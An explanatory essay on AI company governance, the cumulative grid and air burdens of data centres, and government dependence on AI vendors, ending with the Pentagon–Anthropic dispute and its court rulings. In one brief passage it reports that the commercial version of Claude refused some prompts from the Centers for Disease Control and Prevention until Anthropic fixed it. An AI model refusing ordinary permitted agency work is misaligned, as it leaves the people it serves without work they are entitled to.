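A founder with 50.1 per cent of the vote can ignore an impatient investor but still faces other commercial pressures. Each Anthropic founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and would still be worth $4 billion after the promised donations. The company has also promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars and must keep up with rivals to earn it. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, because it believes slowing down works only if the whole industry does it.

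The events at OpenAI in 2023 suggest that investors can influence the outcome of a crisis without formal votes. They had no right to choose the board that dismissed Altman, yet their pressure helped to reverse its decision. A trust or foundation that tried to stop a profitable release might meet similar resistance from investors, customers and staff whose shares would lose value. Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's new committee has publicly faced such a conflict, so nobody knows how either would perform.

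The argument against insulation applies even to honest founders. People who have been right many times may stop listening to critics, and successful founders can surround themselves with colleagues who agree with them. Shareholders who can replace directors could correct such errors without proving misconduct. At Anthropic, the trust could do so if its members recognised the error and the founders and employees did not overrule them. At Meta, outside shareholders would have to persuade Zuckerberg.

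### How companies with unequal votes perform

Investors have accepted unequal voting rights more readily in recent years. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41 per cent of American companies going public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies that had gone public since 1980, those with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points.

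These returns do not show that unequal votes made companies perform better. Founders can insist on extra votes when investors are eager to buy, so the companies with the best prospects are the most likely to have unequal votes. Three years is also a short time to judge a structure that may last for decades.

Research on older companies is less favourable. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) found that American companies with two classes of shares were worth more when insiders owned more of the equity and less when insiders held more of the votes. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste) found that these companies tended to be worth more than similar single-class companies when they went public, but lost that advantage over the following years. A founder's vision may be most valuable early on, before the company changes and the founder's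 skills suit it less.

Findings like these have led the Council of Institutional Investors, an American association of large shareholders, to recommend that extra votes expire within seven years unless shareholders renew them. Anthropic's Class F share has no expiry date and could last as long as three founders stay. The founders' planned donations would also widen the gap between their votes and their ownership, which Gompers and colleagues associated with lower value. However, their sample contained few companies whose founders gave away most of their wealth, and none in which a separate trust elected most of the board.

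All of this research measures value to shareholders. A company could earn high returns by releasing unsafe products that harmed other people, or poor returns by refusing to release them, so share prices cannot be used to judge whether insulating companies from shareholders makes AI safer.

### Shareholders are not the public

Giving every Anthropic share one vote would distribute power more widely, but mainly among people who could afford the shares. At the offer price of $83 a share, someone with $83 million could buy a million votes. Amazon and Google, two of the company's main suppliers, would become the largest voters, with 28 per cent of the votes between them. Most people affected by its models, including nearly everyone outside the United States, would still have no say.

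Shareholders can still help people who own no shares in the company. Fund managers demand information that regulators also use, and a lawsuit over a board's conduct can expose facts in open court. An investor worried about the cost of an accident may ask the same questions as a safety researcher. Shareholders' interests diverge from the public's when caution is expensive and the company would not have to pay for the harm.

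## Adding up the electricity demand placed on one area

People who own no shares in an AI company may still help pay for its data centres through their electricity bills, and some breathe the exhaust from its generators. One large data centre can draw as much power as a city, and companies often build several in the same area. Cumulative demand is the total burden these projects together place on the same grid, water supply or air. Officials mostly review one project at a time, so it's possible that nobody knows the total even when every review is correct.

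### How a data centre gets its power

In most of the United States, a company that plans a data centre first asks the local utility for a certain number of megawatts by a certain date. Engineers then study whether the existing lines and transformers can carry the extra load, and list any upgrades needed. Meanwhile, the company applies to the town or county for permission to build, and to an air-quality agency if it wants its own generators.

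| Decision | Who makes it | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Whether and when to offer service | The local utility | Size, place and date of the request |
| Which grid upgrades the load needs | The owner of the high-voltage lines, under federally approved rules | Whether the lines stay within their limits |
| What the data centre pays for electricity | The state utility commission | Rates, deposits and minimum payments |
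| Whether it may build on the site | The town or county | Land use, noise and often water |
| Whether it may run generators | A state or local air agency, under federal law | Emissions |

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. In its June 2026 *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act*, FERC claimed exclusive authority over how grid companies study the transmission service that a large load needs. It left the terms of retail sales and the siting and construction of data centres to the states.

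PJM Interconnection comes closest to having a regional total. It runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market for about 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM forecasts the region's highest demand and arranges for enough power plants to meet it, but it keeps no queue of customers waiting to connect. It relies on utilities to report their large customers' plans, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026).

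### What a number of megawatts can mean

Reports about data centres often give a single figure for power without explaining what it measures. One project could have six different power figures in its first year.

| Kind of power | Megawatts | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 300 | The utility |
| Contracted | 200 | The utility, sometimes the state commission |
| Connected | 150 | The utility and the owner of the lines |
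| Used at the busiest moment | 120 | The data centre's operator |
| Generated on site at that moment | 50 | The operator; the air permit lists the generators' capacity |
| Drawn from the grid at that moment | 70 | The utility's meter |

A newspaper could accurately call this a 300-megawatt data centre even though the utility never measured more than 70 megawatts. The gap may close later. Owners of PJM's power lines told FERC that many data centres start well below full demand and grow into it. Planners need the contracted figure to decide what to build, but estimating how many chips are running requires the power actually used, including any generated on site.

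### Totals that are too low and too high

A state might review the regional effects of only those data centres of 100 megawatts or more. Five companies could then each propose a 90-megawatt data centre near the same substation. None of the projects would reach the threshold, so together they could add 450 megawatts of demand without anyone reviewing their combined effect.

If the substation has 300 megawatts to spare, an engineer who compares each of the five projects separately with today's grid will conclude that each one fits. An engineer who treats earlier projects as already built will find room for only three, which need 270 megawatts in total. The fourth raises the total to 360 megawatts, so the area needs more equipment.

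A lower threshold would help only partly. FERC proposed to define a large load as a new customer of at least 50 megawatts at a single site, which would cover all five projects. This definition would also stop a company from escaping review by splitting one site among several connections. But if each project were studied separately, no study would show the total demand unless it included the other four projects.

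The opposite error arises when a company files the same request with several utilities because it does not know which can serve it soonest. Suppose it wants one 300-megawatt data centre and applies to three utilities. Each accurately reports 300 megawatts, and a forecaster who adds the reports gets 900. The company will build only one data centre and withdraw the other two requests.

RTO Insider, a trade publication, cited a report that called filing extra requests a "low barrier, low cost, low risk strategy". The same report quoted a former senior director at Google who thought there could be five to ten times as many requests as data centres built. This is one person's estimate, and a utility that divided every request by five would underestimate demand wherever the requests were real.

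The errors can also partly cancel out, which makes them harder to notice. If both examples happen in one region, companies will add 450 + 300 = 750 megawatts. A regional list of requests above 100 megawatts would show 900, which is only 20 per cent too high. But it would include two sites where nobody will build anything and omit all five projects around the crowded substation. To correct both errors, a monitor would need to know which company is behind each request, whatever its size.

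### Why the busiest hour matters

Engineers must build a grid for the hour when customers together draw the most. If Lᵢ(t) is customer i's load at hour t, then:

highest combined load = max over t of Σ Lᵢ(t) ≤ Σ max over t of Lᵢ(t)

The right-hand side adds each customer's own maximum. It is usually too high, because customers reach their maximums at different times.

| Load in megawatts | 3 a.m. | 3 p.m. | 6 p.m. |
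|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 300 | 450 | 700 |
| Offices | 150 | 500 | 300 |
| Data centre | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 750 | 1,250 | 1,300 |

The three maximums add up to 1,500 megawatts, but the grid never has to deliver more than 1,300 at once. The offices use 500 megawatts at their afternoon maximum and 300 at the evening peak. The data centre runs steadily at 300 megawatts all day, so it adds as much to the evening peak as the offices do.

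A data centre that can pause some of its work needs less new equipment, but how much less depends on when it pauses. If this one cut its load by 200 megawatts at 6 p.m. only, the evening total would fall to 1,100, but the grid would still have to deliver 1,250 at 3 p.m. The cut would reduce the capacity needed by only 50 megawatts. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on about 76 gigawatts of new load if the new customers cut their annual consumption by 0.25 per cent, at the times when the grids were most strained. Owners of expensive chips may be reluctant to leave them idle, and some would run gas generators instead, which reduce the load on the grid but add to air pollution.

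### What data centres add to capacity costs

PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plant owners to promise that their plants will be available in a future year. It uses its forecast of peak demand to decide how much capacity to buy. Every winning plant normally gets the same price, so when a higher forecast raises the price, customers pay more for old plants as well as new ones.

PJM (2026) announced in July that it had bought 138,318 megawatts of capacity at auction for $325 per megawatt per day. That comes to about $16.4 billion over a year (138,318 × 325 × 365). The price in the auction for 2024–25 was $28.92, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). At that price, the same capacity would have cost about $1.5 billion.

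Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates how much of this cost comes from data centres by comparing the actual auction result with what it would have been if the demand forecast had left them out. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told the trade publication Utility Dive that it attributed $6.3 billion of the July total, or 38 per cent, to data centres. Over the last four auctions, the figure was $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion, or 46 per cent. The $6.3 billion equals about $94 for each resident of the region, though businesses pay part of it.

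Press reports sometimes quote a different percentage for the same estimate. For the auction of December 2025, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion total, or 40 per cent, to data centres. The annual report by Monitoring Analytics (2026) instead described the $6.5 billion as a 65.5 per cent increase over the roughly $9.9 billion that customers would otherwise have paid.

Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of that $6.5 billion was for data centres that did not yet exist. Customers were therefore committed to paying for forecast demand, and duplicate requests could raise their bills even if nobody built the extra data centres.

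The estimate could be too high or too low. PJM notes that the auction total overstates what customers pay, since utilities with their own plants or private contracts are not exposed to the auction price. But a price cap applied in the last three auctions, and once the price reaches the cap, further demand causes a shortage instead of a higher price. The December auction fell about 6,500 megawatts short of PJM's reliability target, and the July auction also fell short.

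Capacity charges are also only part of the cost of power. According to Utility Dive (2026), data centres' effect on capacity costs made up $10.48 of the $116.53 wholesale price of a megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026, or 9 per cent. The 46 per cent is a share of capacity charges, so treating it as a share of the wholesale price would overstate this effect about fivefold. The 9 per cent omits any effect data centres had on energy and transmission prices, so their full effect was probably larger.

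In slides presented in July, Monitoring Analytics (2026) reported that the total cost of wholesale power rose 50.3 per cent between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Its breakdown implies that energy accounted for about 61 per cent of the increase and capacity for about 34 per cent. It also said that data centres had not caused all of the rise in capacity costs.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells energy data to the industry, blames PJM more than data centres. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reconstructs the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimates that errors in it cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both explanations can be right, because a badly designed auction can turn a given increase in demand into a larger increase in price. Fixing either problem would then remove some of the same cost, so adding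 the two estimates would count that cost twice.

### How much of the forecast demand is real

In October 2025, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents households in utility cases, added up the demand increases that PJM's utilities had submitted for 2028. The total was 32 gigawatts, about as much as some forecasts for the entire country. Building that much would have cost companies about $960 billion, based on the office's figure of about $30 billion per gigawatt.

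PJM has since reduced its near-term forecasts. In January 2026 it cut its estimate of the summer 2028 peak by 4,400 megawatts, or 2.6 per cent, partly because it had vetted large customers more strictly, according to Utility Dive. Later that year it planned a special purchase of 6,800 megawatts to cover its shortage. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies then calculated that PJM might need only 630 megawatts because utilities had lowered their forecasts again (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

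The purchase was meant to cover the gap between demand and supply, so a fall of more than 90 per cent does not mean that 90 per cent of the demand was imaginary. The reduction of 6,170 megawatts equals less than 4 per cent of the region's expected peak. When supply is this tight, a small error in the forecast can create or remove almost the whole shortage.

PJM now requires utilities to ask large customers whether they have filed the same request elsewhere. For the next few years of its forecast, it also looks for firm commitments, such as a contract for service or construction. A 2025 Texas law requires customers of 75 megawatts or more to disclose substantially similar requests and pay at least $100,000 for the initial study. These disclosure rules depend on honest answers because a utility has no complete list of requests in other states to check them against.

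Fees and deposits may discourage duplicates more effectively than questions do. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, charges $10,000 to apply for a large-load study and takes a $100,000 deposit. FERC concluded that deposits would discourage speculative requests. They may deter a speculator with little money, but a 300-megawatt data centre costs about $9 billion at the Maryland office's rate, so another $110,000 for a duplicate request would matter little to its owner.

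In Ohio, the utility AEP obtained a stricter rule in 2025. New data centres there must pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests for power then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the withdrawn requests were presumably duplicates or speculation, but others may have been for real projects with uncertain futures.

### Federal rules on connecting large loads

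In June 2026, FERC decided to send separate orders to the grid operators instead of writing one national rule. Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that each operator must defend its existing rules or propose better ones. FERC told PJM that its rules for studying large loads seemed too unclear to deter duplicate requests or prevent unnecessary construction. It also wanted more openness about who pays for upgrades.

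In July, PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026) proposed a register of large loads, which PJM would share with other responsible bodies and, as far as confidentiality allowed, with the public. When supplies ran low, new large customers that had not brought enough of their own power supply would have to reduce their use before other customers. PJM would also leave additional large loads out of future auctions until they brought enough new capacity. The board acknowledged that it could not charge individual data centres for the costs they caused, because only states control retail rates.

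*FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC accepted only part of PJM's plan for the special purchase because of concerns about who would pay, and that PJM postponed the purchase. In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads. It said the scheme for reducing large customers' electricity use intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). PJM could see the regional problem better than any state, but it lacked the legal power to impose its remedy.

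PJM tried again in November, proposing to study requests from large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A joint study would come much closer to measuring cumulative demand on the grid than separate studies do, but it would take far longer than the 60 to 90 days that FERC had described as timely in June.

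Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that the market monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its next auction, due in December, until it had removed data centres from the forecast. They warned of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs. Bowring wants a separate auction for data centres that cannot supply their own power. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from price rises, but he argues that they cannot keep this promise under PJM's current rules.

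### What the federal government measures

The US government has only estimates of how much electricity data centres use. *Information is Power* (2026), a report by ARI, an advocacy group that favours mandatory disclosure, cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection that data centres will use between 6.7 and 12 per cent of the country's electricity by 2028, up from 4.4 per cent. The upper figure is nearly twice the lower one, even though 2028 is close.

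In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, began three pilot surveys. It identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, and asked each about the energy sources, electricity use and equipment of at least one data centre (EIA, 2026). The agency explained in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren that the procedure it used for the pilots required them to be voluntary (EIA, 2026).

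A voluntary survey can test whether companies understand the questions, but it cannot produce a reliable total because companies may decline to answer or may report on their most efficient site. The agency said it planned to develop a mandatory survey, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Even a mandatory survey would measure only existing use, so forecasters would still need separate information about requests.

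### Turbines on both sides of a state line

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, opened the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. The local grid could not supply all the power xAI wanted at first, so the company brought in gas turbines. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, approved 150 megawatts that November.

The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, counted 35 of them in aerial photographs in the spring of 2025 and put their combined capacity at 421 megawatts. None had an air permit. The county health department had treated them as temporary equipment that could run for up to 364 days without one. In July 2025 the department issued a permit for 15 turbines with a capacity of 247 megawatts.

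Someone who consulted only the power company's decision would have recorded 150 megawatts and missed a power plant with almost three times that capacity. Checking only air permits in early 2025 would have turned up no turbines. Residents relied on photographs, and later thermal images, to learn how many turbines were there and how many were running.

For its second Memphis data centre, xAI put turbines nearby in Southaven, Mississippi, where the Tennessee county has no authority. Mississippi's environmental agency let the first turbines run as temporary equipment. In January 2026, the federal Environmental Protection Agency rejected the argument that such turbines can avoid permits because they are portable. Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines in March.

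Pollution crosses the state line, although each permit covers only one state. For ozone, federal regulators have in the past treated Memphis and its suburbs in Mississippi and Arkansas as a single area. American air law may also require the owner of a major new source to model its emissions together with those of neighbouring sources. Turbines that start up under a temporary exemption do not go through that analysis before they are installed, when it would be most useful.

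The project also brought benefits. City leaders welcomed its tax payments, and xAI paid for new electrical equipment and installed large batteries that can reduce its use of the grid when demand is high. These benefits go mainly to Memphis, but people on both sides of the border breathe the exhaust.

### Ireland adds up its data centres

Ireland has a single national grid operator, EirGrid, and Ireland's statistics office publishes data centres' metered electricity use. Data centres' share of metered consumption rose from 5 per cent in 2015 to 22 per cent in 2024, when they used more than all urban households. These figures measure actual use, so duplicate requests cannot inflate them, but they omit electricity that data centres generate for themselves.

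Because officials could see the total, they could make decisions about it. In 2021 the national energy regulator told grid companies to consider where a proposed data centre would be and whether it could generate its own power or reduce its demand. EirGrid largely stopped offering new connections around Dublin. In December 2025 the regulator adopted a policy that lets new data centres connect if they provide enough generation or storage to match their demand. After a transition of up to six years, they must also meet 80 per cent of their annual consumption from additional renewable sources in Ireland.

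Local people did not get the final decision, even though the demand was visible nationally. South Dublin County Council voted in 2022 to ban new data centres from its area, but a government minister ordered it to reverse the ban. Some companies that could not get grid connections asked for gas connections instead, to generate their own power. Ireland's limits on grid demand may therefore have increased demand for gas, which electricity statistics do not include.

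The American and Irish cases differ in geography as well as in the number of authorities. Ireland is a small country whose data centres cluster around one city, which makes them easier to count. Still, the Irish example suggests that a government can publish an industry's total electricity demand without revealing any one company's business plans.

### Secrecy agreements with local officials

Local officials in the United States often sign confidentiality agreements before a company tells them who wants to build a data centre. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities they examined had signed such agreements. Residents may know only a code name and the name of a newly created company until shortly before a vote.

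Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, and officials often promise it to other large employers too. Landowners might raise their prices if they knew Google wanted a site, and rivals could learn where it planned to expand. These reasons mostly disappear once the company has bought the land, but some secrecy agreements last longer and cover figures that residents need.

In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued to stop a newspaper from obtaining records of how much water Google's data centres used, arguing that the figures were trade secrets. The city settled after 13 months and released the records. Google had used about 355 million gallons in 2021, or 29 per cent of the city's water.

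Secrecy makes both earlier counting errors harder to find. If five neighbouring projects have different code names, residents cannot tell whether they belong to one company or five. If three counties have each promised to keep the same customer's name secret, their officials cannot compare names and discover that they are competing for a single data centre.

### Narrower environmental review of combined effects

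The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. Regulations from 1978 told agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and foreseeable projects, whoever carried them out. Under this rule, an agency deciding on one of the five 90-megawatt data centres would have had to consider the combined effects of all five.

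The first Trump administration removed this requirement in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In 2025 the second Trump administration withdrew the government-wide regulations and left each agency to apply its own procedures. The Supreme Court narrowed the duty further that May, in a case about a railway in Utah. It ruled that agencies don't have to study the effects of separate projects that their decisions might encourage, and that courts should largely defer to agencies on how broad their reviews should be.

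The law still requires agencies to consider a project's own reasonably foreseeable effects, and they may also examine combined effects. But if an agency does not examine combined effects, people who live near a cluster of data centres now have a weaker case against it. A July 2025 presidential order also directed agencies to speed up permits for data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of load.

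Supporters of the changes have evidence that reviews had become too slow. Full federal environmental studies took about four and a half years on average in the 2010s, and the study of the Utah railway ran to 3,600 pages. Delays can also hold back the transmission lines and renewable power plants that would reduce the strain on a grid.

The practical effect on data centres is limited because the act applies only when a federal agency has to approve, fund or carry out a project, and many companies build on private land without federal approval or funding. In those cases, cumulative review depended on state law even before 2025. California, for example, generally requires its agencies to consider combined effects, but many other states have no comparable law.

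### When a large customer lowers other people's bills

Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so a new customer can reduce everyone else's share. In a simple example, a utility spends $800 million a year on its grid and delivers 8 million megawatt-hours, so customers pay $100 per megawatt-hour. A data centre then adds 2 million megawatt-hours of annual demand and pays the same rate.

| Situation | Annual grid cost | Cost per megawatt-hour |
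|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $800 million | $100.00 |
| It uses spare capacity | $800 million | $80.00 |
| It needs $100 million a year of upgrades | $900 million | $90.00 |
| It needs $300 million a year of upgrades | $1,100 million | $110.00 |
| It needs $100 million a year of upgrades, then leaves | $900 million | $112.50 |

Other customers gain if the data centre requires less than $200 million a year in new spending, which is what it would pay at the old rate, and lose if it requires more. Even if they gain at first, they can lose later if the data centre leaves after five years and the utility needs decades to recover the cost of the equipment it built to serve it.

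There is evidence that growing demand can help keep electricity prices down. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, average electricity prices tended to rise less in American states where demand grew more. The Californian utility PG&E estimates that each gigawatt of new data centres could lower its customers' bills by 1 to 2 per cent, although it profits from expanding its grid.

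The comparison of states mostly covers years when grids still had spare capacity. Supply is now short in PJM, so new demand raises the price of all the capacity it buys. One filing that FERC cited linked about 10 gigawatts of growth, largely from data centres in Virginia, to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. Customers elsewhere in the region may pay part of that without sharing Virginia's tax revenue.

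Contracts can protect other customers by making a data centre pay for its own upgrades and keep paying if it leaves early. Ohio's 85 per cent rule imposes the second requirement. It works like the minimum commitments in cloud contracts, but it protects households, which would otherwise have to pay the data centre's share.

### Electricity demand and control

Requests for electricity are among the earliest public signs of where companies plan to put AI chips. A new substation can take years to build, so a company must tell the utility something about its plans long before it starts computing. Energy records can therefore help find large data centres that their owners have not announced.

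A large request also gives a company bargaining power. The company can ask several states to compete for the same project, and a utility that earns a regulated return on new equipment has a reason to welcome the project. In Saline Township, Michigan, a community of about 3,000 people, local officials voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The builders sued and obtained a settlement that let them go ahead, according to *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). Schneier and Sanders also worry that such fights distract people from the wider power of AI companies.

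Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 data centre projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from the tracking project Data Center Watch cited in Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). Schneier and Sanders think opponents mostly stop speculative projects at an early stage, while well-funded ones go ahead. The 75 may also include data centres that companies moved to another county.

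Electricity demand is a poor measure of who controls the computing. A data centre that selects advertisements can use as much electricity as one that trains a leading AI model. The power records for Colossus 1 show a large customer in Memphis, but not that Anthropic is the tenant. If another developer replaced Anthropic and kept the chips equally busy, electricity use would barely change.

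## Public agencies that depend on the companies they oversee

Government agencies buy AI from some of the companies they regulate. An agency that needs a company's product may be less able to investigate the company, penalise it or stop buying from it, because its own work would suffer. Until March 2026, for example, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave users access to Anthropic's model, Claude. In October Anthropic filed a prospectus, which the SEC had to review.

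Dependence differs from lobbying, which works by persuasion. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight held in 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses came from the technology industry, and Leach argues that their accounts of AI made some kinds of regulation seem unworkable or un-American. Senators may have been misled, but they could have ignored the witnesses' advice without losing any service they relied on.

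In regulatory capture, an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates, perhaps because its officials share the industry's outlook or hope to work in it. Officials at an agency that depends on a company may distrust the company and still hold back from acting against it. One way to distinguish dependence from capture is to ask whether officials would act differently if they had a replacement for the company ready.

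Suppose a consumer protection agency uses a developer's model to sort 10,000 complaints a month. Switching to another model would take nine months, but the developer can end the contract on three months' notice. If it did, about 60,000 complaints would go unsorted before a replacement was ready. The agency could still fine the developer or demand documents from it, but it could not credibly threaten to cancel the contract. Officials who know this may avoid opening a case against the developer, even if the developer never threatens to leave. This effect is hard to prove because a case that was never opened leaves few records.

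The buyer and the investigator are often different agencies, which offers some protection. A competition authority can sue a company whose software runs a veterans' hospital. But both agencies may answer to the same president, who can weigh the competition authority's case against the other agency's need for the software.

### How dependence builds up

Many agencies first buy AI at a discount. In August and September 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole US government, announced several of these deals. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged agencies $1 for a year, Google charged 47 cents, and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months. An agency with 50,000 staff that paid $1 for the first year would owe $12 million a year if it later had to pay $20 a month for each of them. The low prices also let an agency try several products before it commits to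 one.

By the time an agency's discount on an AI model ends, its staff have written instructions that suit that model, connected it to their files and built procedures around how it behaves. If the agency replaces the model, it has to test all of this again. Even a different version of the same model can cause problems. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

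Security approvals reduce the number of suppliers that could replace a current one. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If an agency had six months to replace its only approved supplier, and vetting a new one took 18 months, it would be without a model for a year.

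Resellers make it harder for an agency to know which model it relies on. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through other companies' platforms since March 2025. Its contractors also built Claude into their products or used it to create them. An agency may therefore have a contract with a software company but no direct relationship with the developer of the model it uses.

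### Federal rules and what auditors found

The White House budget office addressed vendor lock-in in an April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, which covers contracts from solicitations issued since that autumn. It tells agencies to seek terms that let them move their data and models, pass knowledge to a new supplier and understand prices. It also suggests that they consider requiring contractors to disclose their use of AI. But it exempts national security systems, including the Pentagon's classified networks, and common commercial products that merely contain AI, including much ordinary office software.

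In August 2025, the Pentagon published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI systems. These rights affect whether the military can keep using a system, change it or give it to another contractor. Within five months, the department was in a dispute with Anthropic. The dispute exposed a conflicted strategy, according to *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026).

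Agencies need to know what AI they use before they can apply such rules. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 15 of 20 agencies had incomplete or inaccurate data in their inventories of AI uses. It later found that reported uses of generative AI at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. In a separate November 2024 audit of restrictive software licences, officials at five of six agencies described harmful effects, such as higher costs or fewer cloud providers to choose from.

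Even an accurate inventory may list a tool under the reseller's name and omit the underlying model. After President Trump ordered agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Officials had less time for this work than they would have had before the order.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

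In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to supply AI to the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. That autumn, during talks about a wider deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept two, which prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

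The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI in those ways, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). But it objected to a supplier having any say over lawful military action. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

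Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also gave practical reasons for concern. He said Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a restriction. An Anthropic executive had later questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael feared the company might alter a future version of Claude to suit its views. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, made a related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty by reserving control over lawful uses.

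Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, so requiring use to be "lawful" was a weak limit. He said the restrictions covered broad areas of use, "not operational decision-making", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic said it had no objection to the operation its executive had asked about, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

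The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and it could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Its influence came from the Pentagon's need for new versions as older models fell behind. The Pentagon and its cloud providers could test each new version before using it, though no test can prove that a model will behave well in every situation.

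There is a good democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. That argument supports the government's right to choose a supplier that accepts its terms, which Anthropic did not dispute, but it gives much less support to punishing a supplier that refuses them.

### Two designations and two rulings

On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it did not, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

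Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
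|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and had denied it a fair hearing. She noted that nobody had recorded any concern about a supply-chain risk during the years the government and Anthropic had worked together. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the decision. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very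 close here."

The appeals court's majority held that the broader law does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought a company that trains its preferences into each version could "manipulate" the product and so deny the military a function. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions it had announced.

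The split is partly because the two laws are worded differently, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The judges also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, while the majority thought it had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Besides a designation, Lin was judging public orders from Trump and Hegseth that attacked the company's ideology at length.

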